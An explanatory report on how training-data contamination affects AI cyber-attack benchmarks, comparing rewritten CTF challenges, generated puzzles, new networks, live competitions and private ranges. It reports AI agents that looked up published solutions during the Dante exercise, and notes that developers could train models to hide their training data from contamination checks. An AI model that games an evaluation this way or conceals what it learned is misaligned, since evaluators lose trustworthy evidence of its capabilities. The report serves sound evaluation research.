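No one has estimated how much training-data contamination contributed to the perfect Cybench scores of 2026. Lee and colleagues tested older models on a different benchmark. Milner and colleagues examined recent models on Cybench, but their method can't detect when an agent remembers a solution and carries it out. Published evidence also doesn't show whether scores on InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench come mostly from skill or owe a good deal to memory.

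## Rewriting known challenges while keeping the same solution

A closer comparison is between a known challenge and rewritten versions of it. In February 2026, Honarvar and colleagues published results from their tool, Evolve-CTF. It turns one CTF challenge into a challenge family, a set of rewritten versions with the same underlying solution.

### Twenty-four versions of one program

Evolve-CTF rewrites challenges written in Python. It changes a program's text but not its behaviour, so the weakness remains and the original solution still works. The tool confirms this by running a reference solution on each new version.

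It can make three kinds of change:

- Renaming gives every variable, function and class a new name, either from a list of programming words or as a random string in one or more human languages.
- Insertion adds material that has no effect on the result. The tool can add loops, conditional statements, functions or comments, or a smaller amount of all four together.
- Heavy obfuscation runs the program through a separate tool, PyObfuscator, which renames everything, encrypts any text inside the program and compresses the result. Someone who opens the file can read almost none of it.

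There are six options for insertion (none, one of the four kinds, or all four), and each can be combined with renaming, obfuscation, both or neither. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original.

Evolve-CTF is a kind of generator, since it makes many random choices about names and where to insert code, but these choices affect only how the program looks. In a network simulator such as NASimJax, a new seed can change the route an attacker has to take. An Evolve-CTF challenge family is more like the four altered networks in *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, where names and positions changed but the best plan of attack did not.

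### The scores

Honarvar and colleagues made a family of 24 versions from each of 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF. They tested nine language models released in 2025, four of them also at a high reasoning setting, which gave 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for a total of 24,960 attempts, or 1,040 for each type of version. An attempt failed after three wrong flags or 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). InterCode-CTF attempts also had a limit of 50 messages.

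| Version | Solve rate (%) | 90% confidence interval | Drop from original, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 96.7–99.3 | – |
| Renaming | 97.3 | 95.8–98.9 | 0.7 |
| Added comments | 97.0 | 95.1–98.9 | 1.0 |
| Added conditionals | 95.1 | 93.0–97.2 | 2.9 |
| Added functions | 94.3 | 91.9–96.8 | 3.7 |
| Added loops | 88.5 | 85.4–91.5 | 9.5 |
| All four insertions | 64.0 | 58.9–69.2 | 34.0 |
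| Renaming and all four insertions | 55.7 | 50.3–61.1 | 42.3 |
| Heavy obfuscation | 28.4 | 22.8–33.9 | 69.6 |

Renaming reduced solves by about seven in 1,040 attempts, and its confidence interval overlaps most of the original's. The intervals for added loops, combined insertions and heavy obfuscation lie entirely below the original's, so those drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on added functions is less clear because that interval only just reaches the original's. A small overlap doesn't prove that a change had no effect, because each interval describes a single score rather than the difference between two, and the same models attempted the same challenges in every condition.

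The four kinds of insertion lowered performance more in combination than the sum of their separate effects. Models lost 9.5, 2.9, 3.7 and 1.0 points when each kind appeared alone. These losses total 17.1 points, about half the 34.0 points that models lost when all four appeared together. The combined versions were about as long as the others because the tool added less of each kind, so length alone doesn't explain the larger drop.

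Renaming also seemed to matter more in programs with a lot of irrelevant code. It lowered the score by 7.3 points in programs with added loops and by 8.3 points in those with all four insertions, although the confidence intervals touch or overlap in both cases. Meaningful names may have helped the models find the real code among the additions. After heavy obfuscation, the other changes made little difference. The 12 obfuscated versions all had solve rates between 22.9% and 28.8%.

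### What a model could still remember

The score after renaming is good evidence that these models did not depend on recognising a program's exact wording. A model that needed the original names to match a program to a published solution should have done much worse without them.

But Evolve-CTF leaves other clues in place. It rewrites the program but not the accompanying data. In one Cybench challenge, for example, the file containing the encrypted message stayed the same. The flag also stays the same, so a model that had memorised it could submit it for all 24 versions.

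Memorised flags probably account for few of the successes. They should have worked just as well under heavy obfuscation, but models failed in more than 70% of those attempts. A model could more plausibly have remembered the idea behind a solution, such as the mistake in a particular encryption program. New names and extra loops might make that mistake harder to find, but the memory would still help.

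*RustMizan* (2026) shows how much of a model's knowledge of test material can survive rewriting. It collected programs with 42 known security flaws and deliberately trained three small open models on the test material, including the answers. It then tested the models on the original programs and on versions with changes such as new names, different formatting and rewritten loops. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, as scores from 0 to 100 that penalise both missed answers and false ones.

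| What the model had to identify | Before training, original programs | After training, original programs | After training, rewritten programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable lines | 6.3 | 78.7 | 7.5 |
| Vulnerable functions | 3.5 | 82.1 | 61.4 |
| Type of flaw | 2.5 | 89.5 | 84.6 |

Rewriting removed nearly all of the model's advantage in finding the exact lines, perhaps partly because the changes moved lines to new positions. But the model could still usually name the type of flaw, and often the function containing it. An evaluator who looked only at the line score would have concluded that rewriting had solved contamination.

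The experiment is an extreme case, since the models went through the test material ten times in training. Some of the advantage that remained after rewriting may come from skill the models gained in training rather than recall of particular programs. The task was also to find flaws, not to exploit them. Even so, the experiment shows that a heavily contaminated model can still score high on rewritten programs.

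The same study tested four leading models without this extra training. Rewriting lowered their average score for finding vulnerable lines by 0.5 points, from 21.0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 2.3. Individual cases of recall can still occur when the average barely changes. In one record, Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled a known vulnerability by its official identifier and mentioned line numbers from memory, though its instructions included neither.

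In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the clues outside the program. They used 27 InterCode-CTF challenges and 61 from NYU CTF Bench, which all required the agent to work out how a program functions. First they gave models only the description of each challenge and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 InterCode-CTF flags exactly (7.4%) and at least four consecutive characters of 25.9% of them. Partial matches are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model might guess a word in the flag from the description. On NYU CTF Bench, no model gave a complete flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%.

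The researchers then renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, and retested agents on the ones they had previously solved. InterCode-CTF scores fell by at most 5 points, less than would be expected if the agents had originally succeeded by recalling flags. NYU CTF Bench scores fell by between 7.7 and 30.0 points, depending on the model and the change.

The larger drops may have little to do with memory. Agents made one attempt at each challenge, and the second test included only the challenges they had solved. Some of these successes on the harder benchmark were probably lucky, so a few would have failed on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. The study did not rerun the unchanged challenges for comparison. The number of challenges was also small. The drops for OpenAI's Codex model, 18.8 points after renaming and 12.5 after paraphrasing, would correspond to losing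 three and two challenges out of 16.

### Unfamiliar or simply harder

Rewritten challenges may be harder than the originals even for an agent that has seen neither, so the difference in scores may not measure a generalisation gap alone. The 34-point drop after combined insertions could reflect lost familiarity, added work or both. Uncertainty about the training data also makes the difference harder to interpret.

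Researchers disagree about how to interpret such drops. *RustMizan* cites earlier studies of other programming tasks that found falls of 24% to 49% after rewriting and treated them as evidence of contamination. *RePro* (2026), a study of rewritten mathematics problems, found that many models did worse on the rewritten problems, but some improved on certain ones. It argues that rewriting changes a test in several ways at once, so the results measure how sensitive a model is to the new form. Direct evidence of contamination would require a comparison with the training data.

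*RIDE* (2025), also about mathematics, argues that added difficulty does not cause the drop in scores. It changed only the surface of problems and grouped them as easy, medium or hard by how well ten models had done on the originals. Scores fell by similar amounts in all three groups, and *RIDE* concluded that the models lacked robustness. But the same pattern could appear if the rewrites made every problem harder by about the same amount.

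In Evolve-CTF, some versions of the challenges took agents more work than others. Agents used their tools 4,440 times on the original challenges and 4,535 times on the renamed ones, but 8,776 times on those with all four insertions, an increase from about 4.3 uses per attempt to 8.4. Much of the extra activity was searching long files for relevant passages and reading the lines around them.

Heavy obfuscation did not noticeably increase tool use, but it added a different task. Agents that succeeded usually had to recognise that the program was compressed and unpack it before they could start on the original puzzle. An agent might therefore understand the puzzle but fail because it did not unpack the program.

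Honarvar and colleagues found that 97.9% of all failures came from reaching the token limit. Only 1.1% came from three wrong flags and 1.0% from the message limit. Heavily obfuscated versions dominate these figures, since the published solve rates imply that they account for about 85% of all failures. But the token limit was also the main problem elsewhere. Even if every other kind of failure had occurred on versions without obfuscation, the token limit would still explain about 86% of the failures on those versions:

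(14.6 − 2.1) / 14.6 ≈ 86%.

Here 14.6 is the percentage of all failures that occurred without obfuscation, and 2.1 is the percentage that did not come from the token limit.

Some of these agents might have succeeded with more tokens. In one failed attempt on an obfuscated challenge, DeepSeek V3.2 made a small error when it first tried to unpack the program, then used much of its token budget on approaches that didn't work. It had unpacked the program and seemed to be on the right track when it ran out of tokens.

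The limit was reasonable for the original challenges. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated various token limits on unmodified InterCode-CTF and Cybench challenges and found that gains slowed markedly after about 150,000 tokens. One model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget. But a limit that rarely affects the originals can still stop agents on versions that take twice as much work, which makes the drop look larger.

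More recent tests often allow far more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of token limits with Irregular, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. In one analysis of short cyber tasks, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens, 12.5 times the Evolve-CTF limit. AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in that collection only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports large gains from bigger budgets overall, but the gains differ sharply between benchmarks.

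Running out of tokens also doesn't prove that an agent was close to a solution. When Benkraouda and colleagues raised the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge, Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 14% of the challenges it had failed, and GPT-5 solved 10%. The researchers concluded that most failures came from a lack of skill. But the budget increase was modest, and these challenges had not been rewritten. No one has rerun the Evolve-CTF families with a much larger budget, so we don't know how much of the 34-point drop would remain.

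### How the challenges were chosen

The 98.0% score on the originals is largely a result of selection. Honarvar and colleagues began with 38 Cybench and InterCode-CTF challenges that had Python solutions. They kept the 21 that several earlier models could solve reliably, because making an already unsolvable challenge harder would have taught them little. They then dropped five of those because the files contained deliberate errors that the tool couldn't process or the reference solutions had problems.

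This was a sensible way to study the effect of rewriting, but it limits what the scores can show about skill. A challenge could pass the filter because it was easy or because the earlier models had memorised its solution. The filter also removed nearly all of the harder material, leaving two of the 18 Cybench challenges. The results don't show how rewriting would affect challenges that models solve only some of the time.

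Three of the remaining 16 were trivial. The agent only had to follow explicit or implied instructions to run the supplied program, sometimes with a given file or password. Rewriting the program made no difference, because an agent doesn't need to understand a program to run it. Nearly all the models solved every version, and Honarvar and colleagues argue for excluding these challenges from future tests.

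Their effect on the averages is large. If models solved the three trivial challenges every time, the average solve rates on the other 13 were:

- Original: (16 × 98.0 − 3 × 100) / 13 = 97.5%
- All four insertions: (16 × 64.0 − 3 × 100) / 13 = 55.7%
- Heavy obfuscation: (16 × 28.4 − 3 × 100) / 13 = 11.9%

So about two thirds of the successes under heavy obfuscation came from the trivial challenges. Without them, the drop from the original score would be about 86 points instead of 70.

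Of the other 13 challenges, three involve decrypting a message and ten involve changing a supplied program or working out what it checks for. None requires the agent to break into another machine, so even a perfect score on every version would be little evidence that the agent can attack networks.

The families were more useful for comparing models. Scores on the originals were too close to the maximum to separate the models, but the versions with combined insertions showed clearer differences. Honarvar and colleagues compared every pair of configurations on each version, counting ties as half a win. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with 60.4% of the possible wins, and Mistral's Magistral Medium came last, with 39.5%. A high reasoning setting lowered Gemini's figure to 56.1% but raised GPT-5.1's from 46.4% to 52.4%, so more reasoning did not consistently help.

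Honarvar and colleagues designed the families to test robustness, meaning whether an agent can still solve a challenge when its program looks different. They do not present them as a test of new cybersecurity skills. A rewritten program may be new to the model, but it has the same solution as the public original, so solving it is not enough to show that the model has a general exploit policy.

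## Testing language models on newly built challenges and networks

If evaluators build a target after a model's training ends, the training data can't contain a solution to that exact target. But new targets usually have old parts, such as standard ciphers, known software flaws and common network layouts, so a model may still recognise much of the target. These tests differ in cost, the number of separate targets and whether a later model can take the same test.

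### Generated puzzles

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) introduced Random-Crypto, which generates cryptography puzzles much as CoinRun generates levels. For each puzzle, the program picks one of 50 types of weak encryption, chooses the key or other settings at random, and encrypts a random flag. A language model adds a very short story. The researchers generated 5,000 puzzles for training and reserved 50 others, which they checked by hand, for testing.

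Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was trained and given eight attempts at each test puzzle. The table compares it with larger models that did not have this training. All of them could run code.

| Model | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) | Solved at least five times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 10 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with hints | 90 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained without hints | 88 | 24 |
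| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 16 |
| o3 | 92 | 38 |

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Muzsai and colleagues give a starting score of 35% in their introduction but 10% in their results. They also say the scores after training are for easy puzzles, while the other scores cover all 50. If so, the table exaggerates the gain, and the trained model's lead over GPT-4.1 may not be real.

Even a rise from 35% to 88% would be a large gain on puzzles the model had not seen. But the training puzzles were also easy, so the test was in-distribution, with new keys and flags but the same types of cipher. The score for o3 shows how much general training can help on such a test. The individual puzzles were new to o3, but textbooks have long covered many of these ciphers and their weaknesses.

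The paper used two outside benchmarks to test whether the training helped with other tasks. On 120 challenges from picoCTF, the share solved at least once rose to 18% for the model trained with hints, from either 7% or 10% (the paper gives both figures). The agent could not efficiently handle the files that came with 95 of those challenges. The other 25 make up 21% of the set, so 18% may be close to the most it could achieve. The model trained without hints reached 8%, although it had been the most consistent of the trained models on Random-Crypto. Llama may have seen some of the picoCTF challenges before, because they are public, but that can't easily explain the gain, since the trained and untrained versions shared the same earlier training data.

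The other benchmark had 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. A version of the model that trained first with hints and then without them answered 19% correctly at least once in eight attempts, up from 4%. This is less impressive than it sounds. Even if every question had eight options and one right answer, eight random guesses would include the right one about two thirds of the time:

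1 − (7/8)^8 ≈ 66%.

The agents must therefore often have failed for reasons other than lack of knowledge, such as not giving an answer in the required form. Some of the improvement may have come from better answering habits.

Random-Crypto's code is public, so other researchers can easily generate new puzzles when the old ones leak. They can also test every model on the same 50 puzzles. But even thousands of extra puzzles would not add new types of weakness, because the generator covers only 50 types.

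### Known flaws in new combinations

Teachers had generators for whole vulnerable machines long before language models could attack them. SecGen (Schreuders and colleagues, 2017) builds virtual machines with randomly selected vulnerabilities, so each student can get a different exercise. ALPACA (Eckroth and colleagues, 2019) generates practice networks with chains of vulnerabilities that meet a teacher's requirements. Jiang, Wang and colleagues point out in *RangeFactory* (2026) that experts using earlier generators still had to specify how each new vulnerability could fit into a larger attack.

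RangeBench is a benchmark built by a system that automatically joins known vulnerabilities into longer attacks. The system keeps a network only if an AI agent with full instructions can complete the attack. The benchmark has 287 attack chains, each in four networks of different sizes, for a total of 1,148 networks. Every chain runs through three vulnerable machines, and the agent can reach each later machine only by taking over the one before it.

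Jiang and colleagues tested four models at three levels of information. Each model had one attempt per network at each level, limited to 300 turns and one hour. The table shows the percentage of attempts that completed the whole chain.

| Model | Entry address and goal only | Also a map of the network | Also the services, known flaws and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 55.7 |
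| GLM-5.2 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.1 | 11.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 6.6 | 23.5 |

The map made little difference, but the last package of information, which included the official identifier of each vulnerability, added 35.6 points to Kimi K3's score. Jiang and colleagues warn that the rise may partly reflect the model's familiarity with those vulnerabilities from training. But the package also saved the model from having to find the weak services and necessary credentials itself, so the rise doesn't measure memory alone.

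Memory can also contribute to the lower scores, because an agent that works out what software a machine runs may remember a public flaw in it without seeing the identifier. The vulnerabilities in the collection became public between 2010 and 2026, so models could have been trained on many of them. Only their combination is new. This resembles combinatorial interpolation, except that evaluators don't know which parts were in the language model's training data.

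With full information, the scores also varied by depth and network size. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Took all three, about 7 visible machines | Took all three, about 50 visible machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 50.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.8 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 30.6 |
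| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 19.2 |

Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that took the first machine failed to finish the attack, depending on the model. A test that stopped at one vulnerability would miss these failures. Kimi K3 took the first two machines in 64.2% of runs, so its success rates at the later steps were

64.2 / 73.8 ≈ 87%; 55.7 / 64.2 ≈ 87%.

The third machine was therefore no harder than the second for runs that got that far. The mix of networks differs at each step, because runs on the most difficult networks tend to end early. Still, the comparison suggests that Kimi K3 fell short because ordinary failures added up across the machines, not because the last machine was unusually hard.

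The largest networks lowered success by about ten points for every model. The extra machines were not part of the attack, but agents spent time exploring them. The median run in these networks took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and nearly 64 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so about half or more of their runs used up the one-hour limit. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more time.

RangeBench has 1,148 networks, far more than any collection experts have built by hand, and deploying and checking a candidate for the first time took only 16.2 minutes on average. But the networks are not all independent tests, because the four sizes of each chain share the same attack and the chains reuse 213 vulnerabilities in five basic layouts.

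The selection also favours attacks that an AI agent can already complete with instructions. The checking agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 62.4% of the candidate networks. Kimi K3 retried 150 of the rejected networks and completed 12, so some of the rejected networks had workable attacks, which were probably harder than average.

Jiang and colleagues also collected records of 5,541 attempts on these networks, and suggest that the records could help train future agents. They restrict access to the full records. A developer who trained a model on them could no longer use RangeBench as a held-out test of that model.

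### Live competitions

Capture-the-flag competitions are another source of new challenges. Organisers hold hundreds of these events a year, and the challenges are not public until an event begins. CTFusion, built by Lee and colleagues, lets several AI agents take part through one team account. It sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents don't fill the scoreboard. Each agent still sees a challenge as unsolved until that agent finds the flag.

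The agents entered five events in 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. Their average success rate was 6.3%, less than half their rate on old challenges. GPT-4.1 with the agent system EnIGMA did best, at 9.66%, while three of the six combinations of model and agent system tied for last at 5.11%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 176 challenges, which would mean 17 solves for the best combination and nine for each of the three worst.

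With so few solves, chance could explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues could not repeat the experiment often enough to calculate reliable margins of error, because each competition ended after a fixed time. The models were also old by the time the study appeared in 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would score.

Live challenges are the best protection against remembered solutions, because nobody has published their solutions yet. They may still require a familiar technique, however, and the protection is brief because players often publish solutions after an event. A model released the following year has to be tested on a different competition, which may be easier or harder, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of earlier models. Lee and colleagues recommend prioritizing live tests and using fixed benchmarks as secondary evidence.

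The evaluator does not have to pay anyone to write the challenges, but depends on what organisers offer. CTFusion currently works with competitions on the CTFd platform, which hosted 45 of the 192 online events that Lee and colleagues found for the first eight months of 2025. Live services can also shut down. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) note that the training company Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds, its real-time attack and defence service, and that no one can now reproduce the studies that used it.

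According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, ARTEMIS, a system of several agents, outperformed nine of ten human participants on a live university network with 8,000 machines. A model is unlikely to have read a solution to such a network, but the result covers one organisation, and other evaluators can't easily repeat it.

### Private ranges

A private cyber range gives evaluators a new network they can use repeatedly. The best-known example is The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues described in 2026 and AISI uses in its evaluations. The agent has to steal data from a protected database in a simulated company, whose network has about 20 machines in four subnets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the attack as 32 steps in nine groups, with partial credit for progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

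AISI and its US counterpart CAISI used the range to test Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Two of those US models completed the whole attack, one in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven.

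Ten attempts give a rough idea of how reliably a model can attack this network, but not of how it would do on others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* treats comparisons from AISI's ranges as weaker evidence than those from its narrow tasks, because there are only a few ranges. AISI also warns that an agent's progress alone can't show why it stopped. The agent may have lacked a security skill needed for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

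Building such a range takes expert work, but running it is fairly cheap. AISI puts the cost of a full run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reusing the same range also makes scores from different months comparable. AISI similarly uses the same 70 of its 96 narrow tasks when it compares new models with old ones.

A stable collection of tasks lets evaluators estimate trends. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that the leading models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend.

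A private test can still become too easy. A newer version of Claude Mythos became the first model to clear all of AISI's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This is stronger evidence of skill than a perfect score on public challenges, because the model is less likely to have read a solution. But the test can no longer measure how far the strongest models exceed what it requires.

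The ranges are also easier than many real targets. UK AISI and CAISI note that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and has a route to the goal built in on purpose. They conclude from Kimi K3's single success only that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it and gives it initial access.

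### An open range

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead published their whole benchmark. One part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The other has eight company-like networks with 156 machines, 43 on an attack route and 113 decoys. The researchers ran six systems three times on each task. The table shows the results when the systems received only a starting address. "Best of three" counts anything a system achieved in at least one run.

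| Model | Web flaws, average (%) | Web flaws, best of three (%) | Networks, average (%) | Networks, best of three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6 | 26.4 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 20.9 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 19.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 15.5 | 11.4 | 19.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 12.2 |

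The averages and the best-of-three scores differ so much because the agents were inconsistent. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities, but only 17 of them in more than one run. RangeBench tested each model once on each network under each condition, so its scores don't measure how often a model would succeed on repeated attempts at the same network.

Of the 110 web vulnerabilities, 56 were already public, so models could have read about them. Liu and colleagues inserted another 36, and the other 18 were previously undisclosed flaws in the applications. More specific hints raised GPT-5.5's average to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the networks. As with RangeBench, hints about known weaknesses can help an agent both by narrowing its search and by prompting it to recall them.

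Much of the difficulty was in searching. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. In the networks, agents spent many steps on machines with no useful weakness. They also failed to look for information that an earlier success had made accessible. In one failed case, the agents broke into a company wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the passwords they needed later.

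The agents also found some real vulnerabilities that were not among the 110, including a flaw in the image-generation program ComfyUI that nobody had reported. They can't have remembered a published description of that flaw, so finding it is good evidence that they can discover new ones. An agent limited to a simulator's list of exploits could not show this ability.

Other researchers can repeat these tests, which they can't do with a private range. But the full dataset is now on public websites and may enter the training data of later models. Even when models haven't trained on the tasks, scores from different studies should be compared with care. Liu and colleagues left out 12 network runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Refusals would therefore lower a model's score on RangeBench but not on these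 tests.

### Networks that fight back

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to existing ranges, so a route that an attacker could have learned from an earlier exercise may no longer work. With no defender, the attacking agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, captured 67 of 164 flags on eight networks from an open-source collection. The researchers then tested several defences on two of those networks, with a one-hour limit.

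| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

In their summary, the researchers say that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but this range omits the weakest defence in their table. With one protected machine, the attacker still took 67% of the flags on the small network and 60% to 70% on the large one.

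On the 30-machine network, the complete defences worked by blocking traffic so thoroughly that the attacker could not reach any server. A real company has to keep its servers available to staff and customers, and the flag count does not measure whether the defender did so.

The study also used two private networks from a company that runs exercises for military and government clients. On the first, an attacker using Claude Opus 4.6 took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, and none when the defender used the same model. On the second, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines when there was no defender. A defender using Opus 4.6 reduced that number by 45%, while one using a smaller model did not change it.

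The defenders had large advantages on these networks, including a 30-minute head start, passwords for every machine and full knowledge of the layout. Many of the researchers work for the company that supplied the networks or for Alias Robotics, whose model was the smaller defender.

The study also shows why private networks matter. On Dante, a commercial practice network with published solutions, one team of attacking agents collected 19 of 27 flags. The researchers rejected the run because the agents had looked up solutions. They could confirm only 14 of the flags as legitimate. Agents could not look up solutions to the private networks because none had been published.

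Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see defenders that improve over time as a way to keep the test difficult, since better models would help both attackers and defenders. But changing the defender makes results harder to compare over time. A new attacker might score the same against a new defender as the old attacker did against the old one, even if both had improved a great deal. To measure the attacker's progress, evaluators would have to keep the defender and its instructions the same, and repeat the test enough times to average out variation in the defender's decisions.

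### What developers test in private

AI developers have started to replace their older cyber tests. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five cyber evaluations, including ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, and outside testing on AISI's ranges. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test that follows an attack through several phases with branching paths. Irregular argues that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they must put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

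OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) retired the company's internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because models had saturated both. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI believes that past exposure to these vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one case, after failing to exploit the vulnerability in the task, the model recalled a different known one and succeeded with that.

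OpenAI therefore built a private version with more recent vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it contains 20 serious flaws in V8 that became public between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. The model took full control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it could not have done by relying only on old solutions.

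noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell from 100% on the public test to 39% on the new one. Contamination may explain part of the fall, but the new vulnerabilities could also be harder to exploit, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The public score gives a vulnerability full credit if any of five attempts takes control of the program, and partial credit for lesser progress. With 20 vulnerabilities, counting only those solved would give a multiple of 5%, so the 39% must include partial credit or count individual attempts.

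The private test prevents this model from relying on remembered solutions, but OpenAI has to collect new vulnerabilities for any model whose training data extends past August 2026. Outside researchers can't check the results because they don't have the test set. All 20 vulnerabilities are in one program, V8, so a high score would be better evidence of skill at attacking V8 than of skill at getting through an unfamiliar network.

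## Where the comparison between reinforcement learning and language models fails

The held-out test on game levels works because the same researchers control both the training and the test. They choose the training levels, freeze the policy after training, and draw the test levels from the same generator. Someone who tests a language model on CTF challenges usually controls only the test.

| What the test relies on | Agent trained on generated levels or networks | Language model on a fixed CTF benchmark |
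|---|---|---|
| A known training set | Researchers can list every seed | Developers seldom disclose it |
| A common distribution | One generator produces training and test instances | People pick the challenges from past competitions |
| New test instances | The choice of seeds settles this | Depends on dates and on what the developer collected |
| No outside help | The agent sees only the simulator | The agent may have files, tools and a web connection |
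| No earlier knowledge | The agent starts from random settings | The model has read widely about security |

### An undisclosed training set

Evaluators need to know which challenges a language model trained on to calculate its generalisation gap, but they often don't have this information. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, trace the problem to a change in who chooses the data. Test designers used to specify both the training set and the test set. Now developers choose the training data, which they often keep private, and evaluators choose only the test set, often publishing it.

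Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Only nine developers had released enough information to judge how much their training data overlapped with public tests. Four of them had open training data, and the other five had published an analysis of the overlap or filtered out test material beforehand. The standard was lenient, because the researchers did not assess how good each developer's method was. The survey is also two years old and covers none of the models that led the cyber benchmarks in 2026.

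A published analysis doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-4 was one of the nine, and OpenAI had reported no contamination in its results on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Outside testers then found that the model solved all ten older problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. Comparing old and new problems is the closest outsiders can get to measuring a generalisation gap, but as with the comparison between NYU CTF Bench and live competitions, the newer problems may be harder.

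Researchers have also tried to detect overlap by giving the model a dataset's name and the beginning of a test item, then checking whether it completes the item word for word. Other methods check the probability the model assigns to the rarest words in an item, or whether it has learned the order in which the items were published. Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer can defeat such checks by training the model not to reveal its training data. Some checks also work only if the text appeared often enough in training.

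These methods search for the text of the test itself, so they can miss a competitor's write-up that gives away the solution to a CTF challenge without repeating any of the original wording. Canary strings have the same weakness. These are unique markers that test designers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but someone who writes a blog post about a challenge has no reason to copy the marker.

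Even full disclosure would not make the two kinds of training equivalent. A simulated network is either in a reinforcement learning agent's training set or not, and if it is, the agent has practised attacking it. A language model may have seen only a challenge's program, only its solution, or a discussion of a similar challenge. Measuring a generalisation gap requires a clear division between familiar and unfamiliar instances, which such partial exposure doesn't provide.

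### A collection without a distribution

An agent's average score on 1,000 new Procgen levels estimates its average over all the levels the generator can produce. A score on *Cybench* (2024) does not estimate an average over any larger set of tasks, because its developers chose the tasks by sensible criteria rather than by random sampling. Honarvar and colleagues call such results "pointwise" because they describe performance on a fixed set of unrelated tasks and give little indication of how performance would change if the tasks changed.

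NIST's generalised accuracy is performance across all similar questions, so estimating it requires knowing which questions count as similar. A generator's parameters define that set. With a CTF benchmark, the set could be other challenges from the same competitions, all professional challenges or all software with a security flaw. The same score might be a good estimate for one of these groups and a poor one for another.

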